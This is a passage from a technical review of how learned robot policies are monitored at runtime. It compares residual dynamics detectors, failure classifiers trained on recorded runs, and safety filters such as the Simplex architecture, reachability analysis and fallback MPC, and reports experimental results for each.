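Haider and colleagues tested the detector on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, running, reaching with an arm and pushing an object. At a random moment in each run, they changed the mass of the body, altered the policy's commands on their way to the motors, or applied a constant force. They calculated the AUROC over moments before and after the disturbance instead of over whole runs. It was between 0.85 and 0.96 for severe disturbances, but close to chance, at 0.47 to 0.58, for disturbances of about 1%. The policies lost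 at most 1% of their reward in the runs with these small disturbances, and Haider and colleagues consider such misses tolerable.

Comparing the predictions with the sensor readings was essential. When Haider and colleagues scored each step only by the spread of the 1,000 predictions, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.74. They suspect that the networks often made the same wrong prediction with the same confidence. The quadruped model that Xiao and colleagues trained did become less certain under an unfamiliar disturbance. A model's uncertainty may or may not reveal a fault, then, whereas the prediction error does not depend on the model being uncertain when it is wrong.

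Setting a threshold was harder. The detector's developers tried using the highest score from five healthy runs as the threshold. This gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.92 on the pole task but only 0.60 on the running task. The running episodes were at least five times as long as the others, so their highest score was more extreme and the threshold was too high.

### Tests with changed dynamics

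*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced the first benchmark for this problem in standard reinforcement-learning tasks. It adds eight kinds of anomaly at random moments in seven simulated tasks. Four corrupt the sensors, and the other four change the physics through wind from either side, altered gravity, or altered body parts and motor power. The anomalies are mild enough that the policy does not fail at once, because immediate failure is trivial to detect.

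Averaged over the tasks and four types of prediction model, the AUROC was about 0.94 for sensor faults but only 0.80 for changed dynamics, although changed dynamics generally reduced the policies' reward more. When the monitors used a cumulative sum, they raised alarms on average five to eight steps after the dynamics changed. The monitors also raised alarms at roughly 10% to 18% of normal moments, a rate that Danesh and Fern say must fall by orders of magnitude.

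The results were probably weak partly because their models predicted each observation from earlier observations without the actions. A model without the actions can't distinguish a leg that moves slowly because the policy commanded it from one that moves slowly because its motor is failing. A slow sensor drift barely shows in one step, so predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead detected it better, but the monitor then has to wait at least that many steps to check its prediction.

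Both of these experiments compare moments after a change with earlier moments in the same run, which can mislead. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) took healthy runs and labelled everything after the first third as faulty. Eight of their fifteen detectors, including the ensemble detector, appeared to detect this nonexistent fault, because prediction errors drift over the course of a run. Haider and colleagues got near-chance results on 1% disturbances, which suggests that drift did not inflate their figures much, but nobody ran the same check on the 2021 benchmark.

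Mittag and colleagues remove the drift by comparing each faulty run with a matched fault-free run at the same time step. Using simulated faults from their earlier *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), they measured an average AUROC of 0.917 for the ensemble detector and 0.958 for the best method. On the weakest faults the gap was wider, at 0.827 against 0.923. The best method contrasts a forward prediction with a backward one, but they recommend a simpler version that only predicts forward, because it did about as well and raised its alarms two steps sooner. The simpler version is close to the textbook residual alarm, except that it averages the last 20 scores instead of accumulating them. It also scales the error by what is normal at each time step of the task. A quadruped walking around a building doesn't follow a fixed schedule, so its engineers would need another reference, perhaps the phase of its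 stride.

These averages are weaker evidence about detecting changed dynamics than they seem, because three of the four faults that Mittag and colleagues could apply in every task corrupted the recorded observations. Only the fourth, a stuck actuator, changed the real motion. On a simulated lunar lander, they also scaled the craft's movements directly, and the best AUROC was 0.81 for a sudden change and 0.73 for a gradual one. Predicting the motion still worked better than measuring the Mahalanobis distance of the state from its training data, which ignores motion and scored 0.55 and 0.53 on the same changes.

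A dynamics model may not be necessary. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that two simple statistics, an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to a summary of the training data, match or beat more complex detectors with about 1/600 of the computation. In tests by Mittag and colleagues, simple statistics of recent observations also came close to the ensemble detector, with an AUROC of 0.898, but they took 39 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with 12.5 for the ensemble. The difference in computation matters less than this delay, since the ensemble detector needed about 0.2 milliseconds per step and a robot running at 50 steps per second has 20 milliseconds for each step.

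### A monitor on a real quadruped

All of these tests were in simulation. In *Out of Distribution Detection via Domain-Informed Gaussian Process State Space Models*, Marco, Morley and Tomlin (2023) put a residual monitor on a real Go1. They recorded the robot walking in circles on flat ground for ten minutes and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that yields many plausible versions of the dynamics instead of one. The state was the robot's position in the room and its heading, and the inputs were the commanded forward speed and turning rate.

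At each step, the monitor samples 20 versions of the dynamics and rolls each one forward for 3 seconds, or 30 time steps. It then adds up the squared distances between the predicted paths and the real one:

*L*(*t*) = (1/20) Σᵣ Σₕ ‖*x*(*t*+*h*) − *x̃*ᵣ(*t*+*h*)‖² / 2σ²

Here *x* is the measured state, *x̃*ᵣ is the state predicted by version *r*, *h* runs from 1 to 30, and σ is the measurement noise. Marco and colleagues disturbed the robot in three ways: they tied it to an anchored rope, laid rocks along part of the circle, and prodded it with a pole. The table gives the share of time steps the monitor flagged, first with their own model, whose components they fitted to the robot's recorded motion, and then with a standard Gaussian process trained on the same data.

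| Condition | Fitted model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed walking | 1.8% | 87% |
| Rope | 66.7% | 92.5% |
| Rocks | 64.4% | 98.7% |
| Prodding | 79.0% | 97.3% |

The standard model predicted even ordinary walking so badly that its alarms were useless, which shows how much a residual monitor depends on its model. The fitted model's figures are encouraging, but they are not detection rates, because even a perfect monitor would not have flagged every step. The rope was slack for part of each circuit, and the rocks covered only a section. The experiment also did not test whether an alarm predicted a fall.

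The setup was also favourable, because a motion-capture system supplied the robot's position, which a robot outdoors would have to estimate itself. The researchers set the threshold at half of a scale they computed after the experiment from all four conditions, so it depended on the disturbances it was supposed to detect. The monitor also can't finish scoring a prediction until the 3-second window ends, and a slipping quadruped may be on the ground by then. The robot used the manufacturer's walking controller, and the three-number state contains nothing about the robot's legs, so a weak knee would show up only if it pushed the robot off its path.

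### The adaptation module as an alarm

Robots trained with *RMA* already carry a network that does something similar at the level of the joints. Kumar and colleagues start from the observation that a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded one in a way that depends on friction, payload and the like. In simulation, 17 numbers *e* describe these conditions. An encoder *μ* compresses them into eight, *z* = *μ*(*e*), and the walking policy learns to use *z*. The adaptation module *φ* then learns to recover *z* from the last 50 states and actions by minimizing

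‖*φ*(last 50 states and actions) − *z*‖²

On the real robot, where nobody knows *e*, the module produces a new estimate ten times a second.

An engineer could turn this estimate into an alarm with little work. The simulator can supply the values of *z* for the whole training range, and the monitor could compute each new estimate's Mahalanobis distance from them. A large distance would suggest a floor or a load outside the training range. A sudden jump might indicate that something had just broken.

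But the module has only learned to output values that occur in the simulator. If the friction coefficient is 0.02, below the training minimum of 0.05, its training doesn't determine whether it will extrapolate to an extreme estimate or return roughly the estimate for 0.05, which looks ordinary. Kumar and colleagues say that the training conditions should encompass what the robot will encounter, but an alarm is needed for the cases where they don't.

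Different causes can also produce the same estimate. A heavy load and a weak motor both make a leg sag, so a failing knee might be mistaken for a permitted payload. Kumar and colleagues note that some conditions have identical effects on what the robot can observe. They see compressing the conditions into eight numbers as a partial solution, because the policy has to choose the right action but doesn't have to identify the cause. The ambiguity is a defect in an alarm, however, because pushing harder is a sensible response to a load but may destroy an overheating motor.

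A dynamics model could check the estimate by using it as an input to predict the next state. If the residual then falls to its normal level, the estimate explains the motion. If the residual stays high, something is happening that the estimate's eight numbers can't represent. This may be a better design, but the alarm would still come from the residual.

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that uses such an estimate as an alarm. The closest work uses it for control. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) estimates a quadruped's physical parameters from its recent motion and tests the resulting policy with a locked joint and with added payloads, some slightly beyond the training range. One version estimates named quantities, which would be easier to check against a limit than eight abstract numbers. However, the experiments measure how well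 the robot walks, not whether the estimates could serve as an alarm. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes the *RMA* estimate as "a proxy for system identification", which means working out a machine's properties from its behaviour. The paper adapts a trained policy to dynamics that may lie outside its training, but it does so for a specific target condition, so somebody must already know that conditions have changed.

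### Faults hidden by good control

A good feedback controller keeps the motion normal, so it can hide a fault from a monitor that only observes motion. Suppose a quadruped's knee needs a torque of 11 newton-metres to hold up the body, and its motor produces 55 newton-metres for every radian between the target angle and the actual angle. The healthy knee settles 0.2 radians below its target. If the motor drops to half strength, the gap doubles to 0.4 radians and the leg sags. The policy may respond by raising the target by 0.2 radians, which brings the knee back to its usual angle. A monitor that reads only joint angles would then not detect the fault. A model that also receives the target predicts a knee angle 0.2 radians higher than the measured one, so the residual persists as long as the fault does.

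The pole-balancing results of Haider and colleagues fit this explanation. The policy lost only 2% of its reward under severe disturbances, and the six detectors that did not use the actions scored between 0.39 and 0.55. Adding the actions to two of them raised their scores to about 0.65, and the ensemble detector reached 0.96.

Those alarms were mostly false if only failures count, because the pole stayed up. They may still be useful. The half-strength knee can support the body in a slow walk, but the robot might need the lost torque when it stumbles. An alarm of this kind is a reason to slow down or schedule a repair, but probably not to take control away from a policy that is still working.

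Recording the actions does not reveal a fault if something downstream compensates for it. If a motor's electronics raise the current by themselves, the joint follows its commands as before, and the monitor has to measure the current to detect the fault. Adaptation can also remove the evidence quickly. *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2025) describes a controller for a simulated two-legged walker that steers the robot towards the states a learned model predicts. After a sudden change in actuator strength, the controller rapidly reduces the gap between the predicted and actual states. In the earlier example with a threshold of 5, a residual that returned from 2 to 1 after six steps would raise the cumulative sum to only 3 before it fell back to zero. The monitor could instead track the size of the controller's correction, which stays high while the fault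 lasts.

### Faults that show only in some motions

Some faults have no effect until the robot makes a particular movement. A foot that presses on wet tiles with 40 newtons at a friction coefficient of 0.2 can transmit 8 newtons sideways before it slips. If a slow, straight walk needs only 5 newtons of sideways force, the robot moves exactly as it would on dry ground, and no monitor of its motion can distinguish the two floors. When the robot turns and needs 12 newtons, the residual between its predicted and measured motion jumps, but the foot is already sliding. The robot could scuff a foot on purpose to test the floor before turning, although this takes time and could cause a stumble.

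Mittag and colleagues simulated a fault of this type, which weakened the motion only when the policy took certain actions. They tested detectors only in environments where the fault passed preliminary checks, and it failed those checks in four of the six. In two of those four, it failed because the policy took the triggering actions too rarely or too often. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, their best method scored about 0.90 and the ensemble detector scored 0.60. With a simulated two-link pendulum, no detector scored above 0.65.

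A robot can also fail while moving predictably. Mittag and colleagues acknowledge that a model of transitions can't detect a robot in unfamiliar territory if each movement remains predictable. They added a distance score to catch such cases, and it didn't improve detection. But the faults in their main comparison all disturbed the transitions too, so the test was unlikely to show a benefit. A quadruped walking steadily towards the top of a staircase produces normal residuals until a foot misses the floor. The arm that usually failed with the green towel poses the same problem, since a model of its joints could predict every movement correctly while the spill stayed on the table.

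## The case for training detectors on recorded failures

Some engineers train a classifier on recordings of both success and failure so that it can catch failures in which the robot moves normally, as with the green towel. They consider novelty a poor sign of failure, especially for vision-language-action models, which are meant to follow instructions that were not in their training data. *SAFE* (2025) cites success rates of 30% to 60% for these models on unfamiliar tasks. A monitor that treated every unfamiliar task as a failure would interrupt all of those successes.

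Proponents also argue that a large policy's activations, the numbers its network computes between the camera image and the motor command, already contain signs of trouble. The idea comes from research on language models, where small classifiers applied to activations can help tell true answers from invented ones.

Failures have also become easy to record. OpenVLA, an open-source policy, fails in about 46% of its runs on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, so 500 runs yield about 230 failures. A company with a fleet of robots accumulates real failures as the robots work. A team already needs some failures to choose a detection score, so it may as well train a detector on them.

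### From recorded runs to a score

SAFE's developers run a policy on several tasks and label each run only as a success or a failure. At every step they take the activations from the network's last layer and combine them into one list of numbers, *e*(*t*). A small network *g* turns this list into a single number, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. The detector's score is the running total:

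*s*(*t*) = Σ σ(*g*(*e*(*τ*))), summed over all steps *τ* up to *t*

Training pushes the total towards its maximum, *t*, on failed runs and towards zero on successful ones. Another version uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a summary of earlier steps. Both versions typically train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond per step. The threshold is a conformal band like the one in FAIL-Detect. It is calculated from successful runs alone, so the recorded failures affect the score but not the threshold.

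The LIBERO simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a detector could look perfect just by counting steps. To make the test fair, the SAFE paper evaluates detectors on each run only up to the length of the shortest run of that task.

### Which moments count as failure

Most of a failed run may be faultless. A robot that picks up a carrot, carries it to a bowl and drops it at the rim did everything right until the end, but SAFE's labels turn every step into an example of failure. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, try to find the telling moments without asking anyone to mark them. Their detector gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and training compares only the highest score in a failed run with the highest in a successful one:

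loss = max(0, *m* − highest failed score + highest successful score)

With a margin *m* of 0.5, peaks of 0.7 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.2, and training pushes the peaks further apart. The failed run's peak can come anywhere in the run. Another term takes the step where the score rises most sharply as the onset of failure, and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it. On LIBERO-10, balanced accuracy was about 19 percentage points higher with this training than with a version that gave every step in a run the same label.

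Other researchers handle the problem more simply. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) raise the label steadily from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at its end. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) leave out everything before the onset. They place the onset at whichever comes first, the last time the robot drops the object or the step by which 90% of successful runs had reached a stage that the failed run never reaches. This requires a person or a simulator to divide the task into stages.

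### What the detector reads

Activations mix the appearance of the scene with the behaviour of the policy, and they may be unavailable if the policy is closed. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only two numbers from the planned actions. One is the mean squared difference between successive plans where they overlap, much like the inconsistency score of Seligmann and colleagues. The other is the size of the plan, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared commands. Size is included because oversized corrections often precede failure. A recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters takes these two numbers as input, along with the fraction of the time limit that has passed and an encoding of the instruction.

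ReAP estimates the risk of failure both in the current scene and after the robot's planned actions. One network learns from camera images to tell failing scenes from successful ones. A second takes the current scene and the planned actions, and predicts the first network's compact description of the resulting scene. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk exceeds its threshold. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, the first alarm came on average 33% of the way through a failing run, against 64% for SAFE, with missed failures counted as 100%. But ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.77, below the 0.81 of FIPER, which needs no failures for training. With another policy, π0, ReAP's alarms were no earlier than SAFE's and its accuracy was no higher than RND's, although it had the best combined score for accuracy and timing with both policies. The second network learned the effects of actions from recorded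 runs, so its predictions may be wrong once a motor has weakened.

A monitor can detect trouble from a policy's activations without training on any failures. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear function to the activations of the policy π0.5 on successful runs to estimate the fraction of the task remaining. If successful runs last 200 steps on average, half the task should remain at step 100. If the estimate at that point is 0.8, the robot is behind schedule, and the score is the difference, 0.3. The method achieved an AUROC of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. These results support the claim that activations contain signs of failure, but they weaken the case for collecting failures. The score keeps rising when a run lasts longer than average, so a slow success can resemble a failure.

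An alarm based on raw activations doesn't indicate why it was raised. Ahmed and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the activations as thousands of features, only a few dozen of which are active at once. They name a feature after a concept, such as "gripper near the bowl", only if the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature is active. The monitor computes a weighted sum of how long each named feature has been active and how often it has switched on and off. If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, the alarm can report that the policy closed the gripper too early. With π0.5 in simulation, the monitor caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms. Without the named features, it caught 95% of failures with 6% false alarms.

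### Results on new tasks

SAFE kept some tasks out of training. In simulation, the AUROC of the running-total version averaged 0.81 on tasks seen in training and 0.78 on unseen ones. The best competing method on unseen tasks, which measures whether the activations lie closer to recorded successes or to recorded failures, scored 0.74. SAFE's AUROC dropped much more on a real Franka arm, from 0.87 on seen tasks to 0.64 on the three unseen ones. The data for that test included 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. In three of the five combinations of policy and test setting, SAFE also raised more false alarms on unseen tasks than its conformal target allowed.

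Park and colleagues repeated this kind of test with their own detector and the running-total version of SAFE. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE, seen tasks | Hide-and-Seek, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Hide-and-Seek, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| π0.5, VLABench (simulated) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
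| π0.5, cubes (real arm) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, kitchen (real arm) | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The results for unseen tasks on a real robot arm are impressive, but all of the results are averages over lenient false-alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%.

Huang and colleagues tested how well their detector, ActProbe, separates failures from successes in the first quarter of a run. On unseen tasks in four simulated settings, its AUROC averaged 0.74, against 0.65 for SAFE. Part of this advantage does not come from failure data. In the three settings where successive plans overlap, ActProbe averaged 0.74, while a simple consistency score with no training on failures averaged 0.68.

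The simulated comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues is the clearest evidence that failure data help on new tasks, because it gives SAFE and the novelty score logpZO the same activations. With all six tasks in training, SAFE had an AUROC of 0.93 and logpZO 0.90. When the researchers trained on three tasks and tested on the other three, SAFE still scored 0.90 but logpZO fell to 0.63. A detector trained on failures can apparently learn to ignore differences between tasks that raise a novelty score. However, FIPER's entropy score, which also uses no failures, scored 0.84 on the unseen tasks, so the weakness of novelty scores explains much of the gap between SAFE and logpZO.

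### How early the alarm comes on a real arm

Ahmed and colleagues tested their monitor on a real arm that had to place a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. The arm failed in 11 of 19 attempts. The researchers had specified several variants of the monitor in advance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.64 to 1.00. It caught 8 of the 11 failures and raised one false alarm in the 8 successes. The interval is so wide that the monitor could be mediocre or perfect. Choosing the best variant after the test also inflates the result. The main version scored 0.70, with an interval that included chance.

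On the stove task, the median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The operator usually stopped it about two seconds after things went wrong, so the typical alarm came at roughly the moment the failure began. The share of alarms that came before the failure began is available only from simulation, where it was between 7% and 21% with OpenVLA, depending on the set of tasks. Ahmed and colleagues prefer a low share, because an earlier alarm may be a response to an incidental difference between runs. But at these rates, a fallback controller would receive at least 79% of the alarms once the failure had started.

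### New tasks and new kinds of failure

Critics object that a detector can work on an unseen task yet fail to detect an unseen kind of failure. Suppose a detector trains on runs in which an arm misses cups and drawer handles, then monitors an arm opening a door. If the arm misses the door handle, the task is new but the failure is familiar. If a gear slips in the wrist or someone has moved the camera, the failure may be new, even on a task from training. This second case matters more for detecting unanticipated failures.

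A detector can score well on unseen tasks even if it cannot detect new kinds of failure. If 90% of the failures on a new task are of familiar kinds, and the detector catches 85% of those and none of the others, its overall detection rate is still about 77%.

None of the tests described above leaves a kind of failure out of a classifier's training data to see whether the classifier can still detect it. SAFE, Hide-and-Seek and ActProbe hold out whole tasks, as do Bhardwaj and colleagues in their comparison. Ahmed and colleagues hold out starting positions and one task per set with OpenVLA, new object layouts with π0.5, and one attempt at a time on the real arm. Liu and colleagues report one figure per policy for all ten LIBERO-10 tasks. Progress Probes is a partial exception because it trains on no failures, so every kind is new to it. Its AUROC of 0.78 on real tasks is therefore more relevant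 to unforeseen failures than a higher figure from a classifier trained on failures similar to those in its test.

The real-arm tests by Ahmed and colleagues show how narrow a range recorded failures can cover. All 11 stove failures involved the lid, so the monitor was tested on each one after training on ten other lid failures. In a second task, stacking cups, the best variant caught all six failures at the second cup but missed all four at the first, even though it had trained on the other three each time. The researchers explain that these attempts ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned to recognize.

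SAFE's early alarms raise a similar doubt. With one policy, π0-FAST, SAFE flagged 40% of failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly moved. It had probably learned which scenes tend to end badly for that policy. That knowledge is useful in a familiar kitchen but would not help if a motor failed halfway through a run.

### Signs that failures may share

Proponents can reply that different causes eventually produce similar-looking failures. A displaced camera, a worn gear and an unfamiliar towel might all leave an arm frozen, shaking or closing its gripper on air. A detector that has learned these late signs can recognize the failure without having encountered its cause.

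SAFE supports the case for training on recorded failures with a two-dimensional map of π0-FAST's activations on LIBERO-10. Activations from failing runs of different tasks gathered in one region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". One run's activations entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

The appendix to *SAFE* suggests a narrower explanation, that the shared region may reflect one common kind of failure rather than a sign that different kinds have in common. On these tasks, π0-FAST failed mainly when its actions became unstable and the arm moved out of the camera's view. OpenVLA mostly failed by freezing or shaking in various positions, and its failures formed several small clusters. SAFE still reached an AUROC of 0.73 on unseen tasks with that policy, so a detector does not need a single region to work. On the real Franka arm, the map showed no clear separation between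 success and failure, and the developers suspect that the failures there were too varied to have a common meaning. SAFE's AUROC on unseen tasks was also lowest there.

The reply is most convincing when an unforeseen cause makes the robot struggle in a familiar way. A worn gear that makes the gripper miss repeatedly would probably trigger a detector trained on missed grasps. But an arm that wipes smoothly with the wrong towel, or picks up the wrong cup without hesitating, may show none of the late signs, and ActProbe would not flag its plans.

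All of these experiments used robot arms, which can freeze or miss for several seconds before anything breaks. A walking robot may show late signs of failure only as it starts to fall, which is also a problem for predictors trained on recorded falls.

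## The case for guarding a boundary of recoverable states

Control theorists design the system to check, before each action, whether a trusted controller could still save the robot afterwards, rather than wait for signs of failure. If it could, the learned policy may act, however strange the scene is; otherwise, the trusted controller takes over immediately. An unfamiliar object, a software bug and a poorly trained network can all make a policy drive too fast towards a wall. The check blocks the command in each case, even though nobody listed the causes in advance.

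The check also does not trigger on harmless novelty. A perfect novelty monitor would have raised an alarm for every simulated Go1 that stayed upright despite damaged motors, but a filter that guards recoverable states would not have needed to intervene as long as a fallback could still keep the robot up.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this kind of supervision runtime assurance. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues introduced in the 1990s. It has three parts. An advanced controller, such as a learned policy, does the task well but has no proof of safety. A backup controller does less, but is simple enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the robot safe if it starts in certain states. A decision module checks each proposed action and chooses which controller to use. Flight envelope protection in airliners applies a similar idea to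 pilots' commands.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the switching rule precisely. Suppose that an action *u* takes the robot from state *s* to state *f*(*s*, *u*) in one time step, and that the backup would choose the action *β*(*s*). The backup's recoverable set *R* is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the backup never leaves:

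if *s* is in *R*, then *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)) is in *R*

The decision module switches to the backup whenever the policy's next action would take the robot out of *R*. Looking one step ahead is enough, because the backup can keep the robot safe indefinitely from any state in *R*.

### A vehicle that has to brake

For a vehicle heading towards an obstacle, the backup can simply be full braking. At speed *v* with a braking limit *a*, the vehicle stops after *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed in that time is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/2*a*. If a delay *τ* passes before the brakes respond, it covers another *vτ* at full speed. The filter must therefore switch before the distance to the obstacle falls to

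*d* = *v*²/2*a* + *vτ*

A robot moving at 10 m/s, with a braking limit of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, travels 3 m before it starts braking and 10 m while braking, so it needs 13 m to stop.

The proof assumes that *a* is 5 m/s², so the guarantee holds only for a vehicle that can brake that hard. If the road is icy and the brakes achieve only 1 m/s², the vehicle needs 53 m to stop. The filter still switches 13 m from the obstacle, which is 40 m too late. After the delay, the vehicle has 10 m left to brake and hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s.

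With a sensor range of only 20 m, always assuming ice lowers the vehicle's top safe speed from about 13 m/s to 6 m/s, even on dry roads.

### Switching back

In the original Simplex design, the backup stays in control until someone re-enables the advanced controller. Phan and colleagues wanted the robot to finish its task, so they let the policy resume control. If it did so as soon as its proposed action was recoverable, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. To prevent this, they propose either simulating the policy for several steps and returning control only if it would not trigger the switch again, or waiting until the robot is well inside the boundary.

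They used the second remedy on a simulated rover that drives between obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the backup takes over if the next action would bring the nearest obstacle within 0.41 m. This distance consists of 0.2 m for braking, 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for objects that protrude between the sensors. The policy resumes only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs. While it drove, the system retrained the policy with a penalty for unrecoverable actions. On 1,000 test starts, the original policy triggered the switching rule in 100 runs and the retrained one in 8.

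In a separate pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues trained some networks behind a filter that replaced every unrecoverable action, so the networks learned only from the corrected actions. These networks proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that received a penalty for such actions proposed none. A filter can therefore prevent a policy from learning from its mistakes, which leaves the robot dependent on the filter.

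### Computing the boundary

Most robots have no simple formula like the one for braking. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the recoverable set from a model of the robot's dynamics. An engineer first defines a margin *ℓ*(*s*) that is negative when the robot has failed, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value *V*(*s*) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from state *s* onwards:

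*V*(*s*) = min{ *ℓ*(*s*), max over *u* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *u*)) }

The value of a state, *V*, is the smaller of its present margin and the best value that any action can reach next. The recoverable set contains every state where *V* is at least zero, and the safest action is the one that leads to the highest value. If the vehicle can only brake and has no delay, *V* is *d* − *v*²/2*a*. At 10 m/s and 15 m from the obstacle, *V* is 5 m, so the vehicle can stop with 5 m to spare. At the same speed but 8 m away, *V* is −2 m, and the vehicle can no longer avoid a crash.

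The set of recoverable states found by reachability analysis can be larger than the one in the Simplex architecture, which depends on a particular backup controller. A vehicle too close to an obstacle to stop may still be able to swerve around it, and reachability analysis counts that state as recoverable if the vehicle model includes steering.

Engineers can also allow for disturbances by requiring the robot to survive the worst disturbance *w* within some bound:

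*V*(*s*) = min{ *ℓ*(*s*), max over *u* of min over *w* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *u*, *w*)) }

The calculation of recoverable states assumes a maximum size for a disturbance, whatever its cause. If engineers allow for a sideways pull of up to 20 newtons on a quadruped's leg, the calculation covers any such pull, whether it comes from a gust of wind, a child's hand or a strip of packing tape. Engineers don't have to predict each cause, which is a strong argument for the approach. But a larger bound leaves fewer recoverable states, so the filter interrupts the policy more often.

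The calculation also grows rapidly with the number of dimensions, because the classical method stores a value for every cell of a grid over the state space. At ten cells per dimension, a simple car with two position coordinates and a heading needs 1,000 cells, while a quadruped's twelve joint angles and twelve joint speeds alone would need 10²⁴. Researchers can therefore compute exact boundaries only for simple models, and they approximate the rest with neural networks.

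### Replacing an action or correcting it

Switching discards the policy's action entirely, even if a small change would have made it safe. Filters based on control barrier functions look for the smallest sufficient correction. A barrier function *h* is positive inside the guarded set and zero at its boundary, and every permitted action must satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The robot may approach the boundary, but it must do so more slowly as it gets closer, and the constant *α* sets the allowed speed at each distance. At each step, the filter considers the actions that meet this condition and picks the one closest to the policy's proposal.

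For the vehicle, *h* can be the stopping reserve, *d* − *v*²/2*a*. If *α* is 1 per second and the vehicle is 15 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, the reserve is 5 m and may shrink at no more than 5 m/s. It would shrink at 10 m/s if the vehicle kept its speed, so the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s², half the limit, and leaves the steering to the policy. A switching filter would not brake until the vehicle was 13 m from the obstacle, and would then brake fully.

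Correction makes the robot's motion smoother, but the filter has to solve an optimization problem at every step. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, warn that the problem may have no solution at some step, which leaves the robot without a safe command. Both types of filter also need an accurate model. On ice, where the model is wrong, the barrier function in the example overestimates the reserve and the switching rule acts too late.

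### Backups without a proof

Proving a backup safe in advance is often impractical, especially if the backup is itself a neural network. Mehmood and colleagues replace that proof with a check at every step. The policy proposes a command, and the backup extends it into a sequence that should end in a permanently safe state, such as a standstill. The decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe, the module stores it and executes the first command. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the robot continues with the sequence stored earlier.

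The robot therefore always has a checked way to stay safe, even if both controllers produce bad outputs. The proof requires a safe sequence at the start, a correct decision module and an accurate model of the system.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards one another across a circle. The backup used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. When three aircraft flew using only these networks, two passed within 175 ft (53 m) of each other, whereas Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 ft apart. With fifteen aircraft, the closest pass was 1,500.5 ft against a required 1,500 ft. Half a foot was enough because the simulated aircraft behaved as the decision module predicted, but real aircraft would need a margin for error.

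The module can include a margin for bounded sensor errors or disturbances by computing all the states they could lead to. For seven simulated ground robots, this took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

### Keeping an escape route when perception fails

All of these filters need to know the robot's state. A drone that uses a camera to find its position may lose track of it in heavy rain, just when it needs to know where to land. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this with model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short way ahead, executes the first action and plans again.

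The controller makes two plans at every step. The main plan uses the camera, and the fallback plan uses only sensors that engineers trust to keep working. The fallback plan must lead to a state where the robot can stay safe without the camera, such as on the ground in an empty field. Both plans begin with the same action, so if a monitor detects a perception fault at the next step, the robot can continue with the fallback plan it made before the fault.

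This requirement changes how the robot behaves even when nothing is wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road it was not allowed to land on. It slowed down on the near side until it found a fallback plan that reached the far side. A drone that planned its fallback only after losing vision came down on the road.

The monitor that triggers the fallback uses a novelty score, so the design combines a guarded boundary with the kind of detector that its proponents hoped to avoid. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, but they bound the rate of missed faults instead of false alarms, which requires recorded faults:

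P(missed fault) ≤ *δ* + 1/(*N* + 1) + *D*

Here *δ* is the chosen risk, *N* is the number of recorded runs with a perception fault, and *D* measures how much later faults differ from the recorded ones, from 0 for the same distribution to 1 for no overlap. If a fault is completely new, *D* can be 1, and the bound then provides no guarantee.

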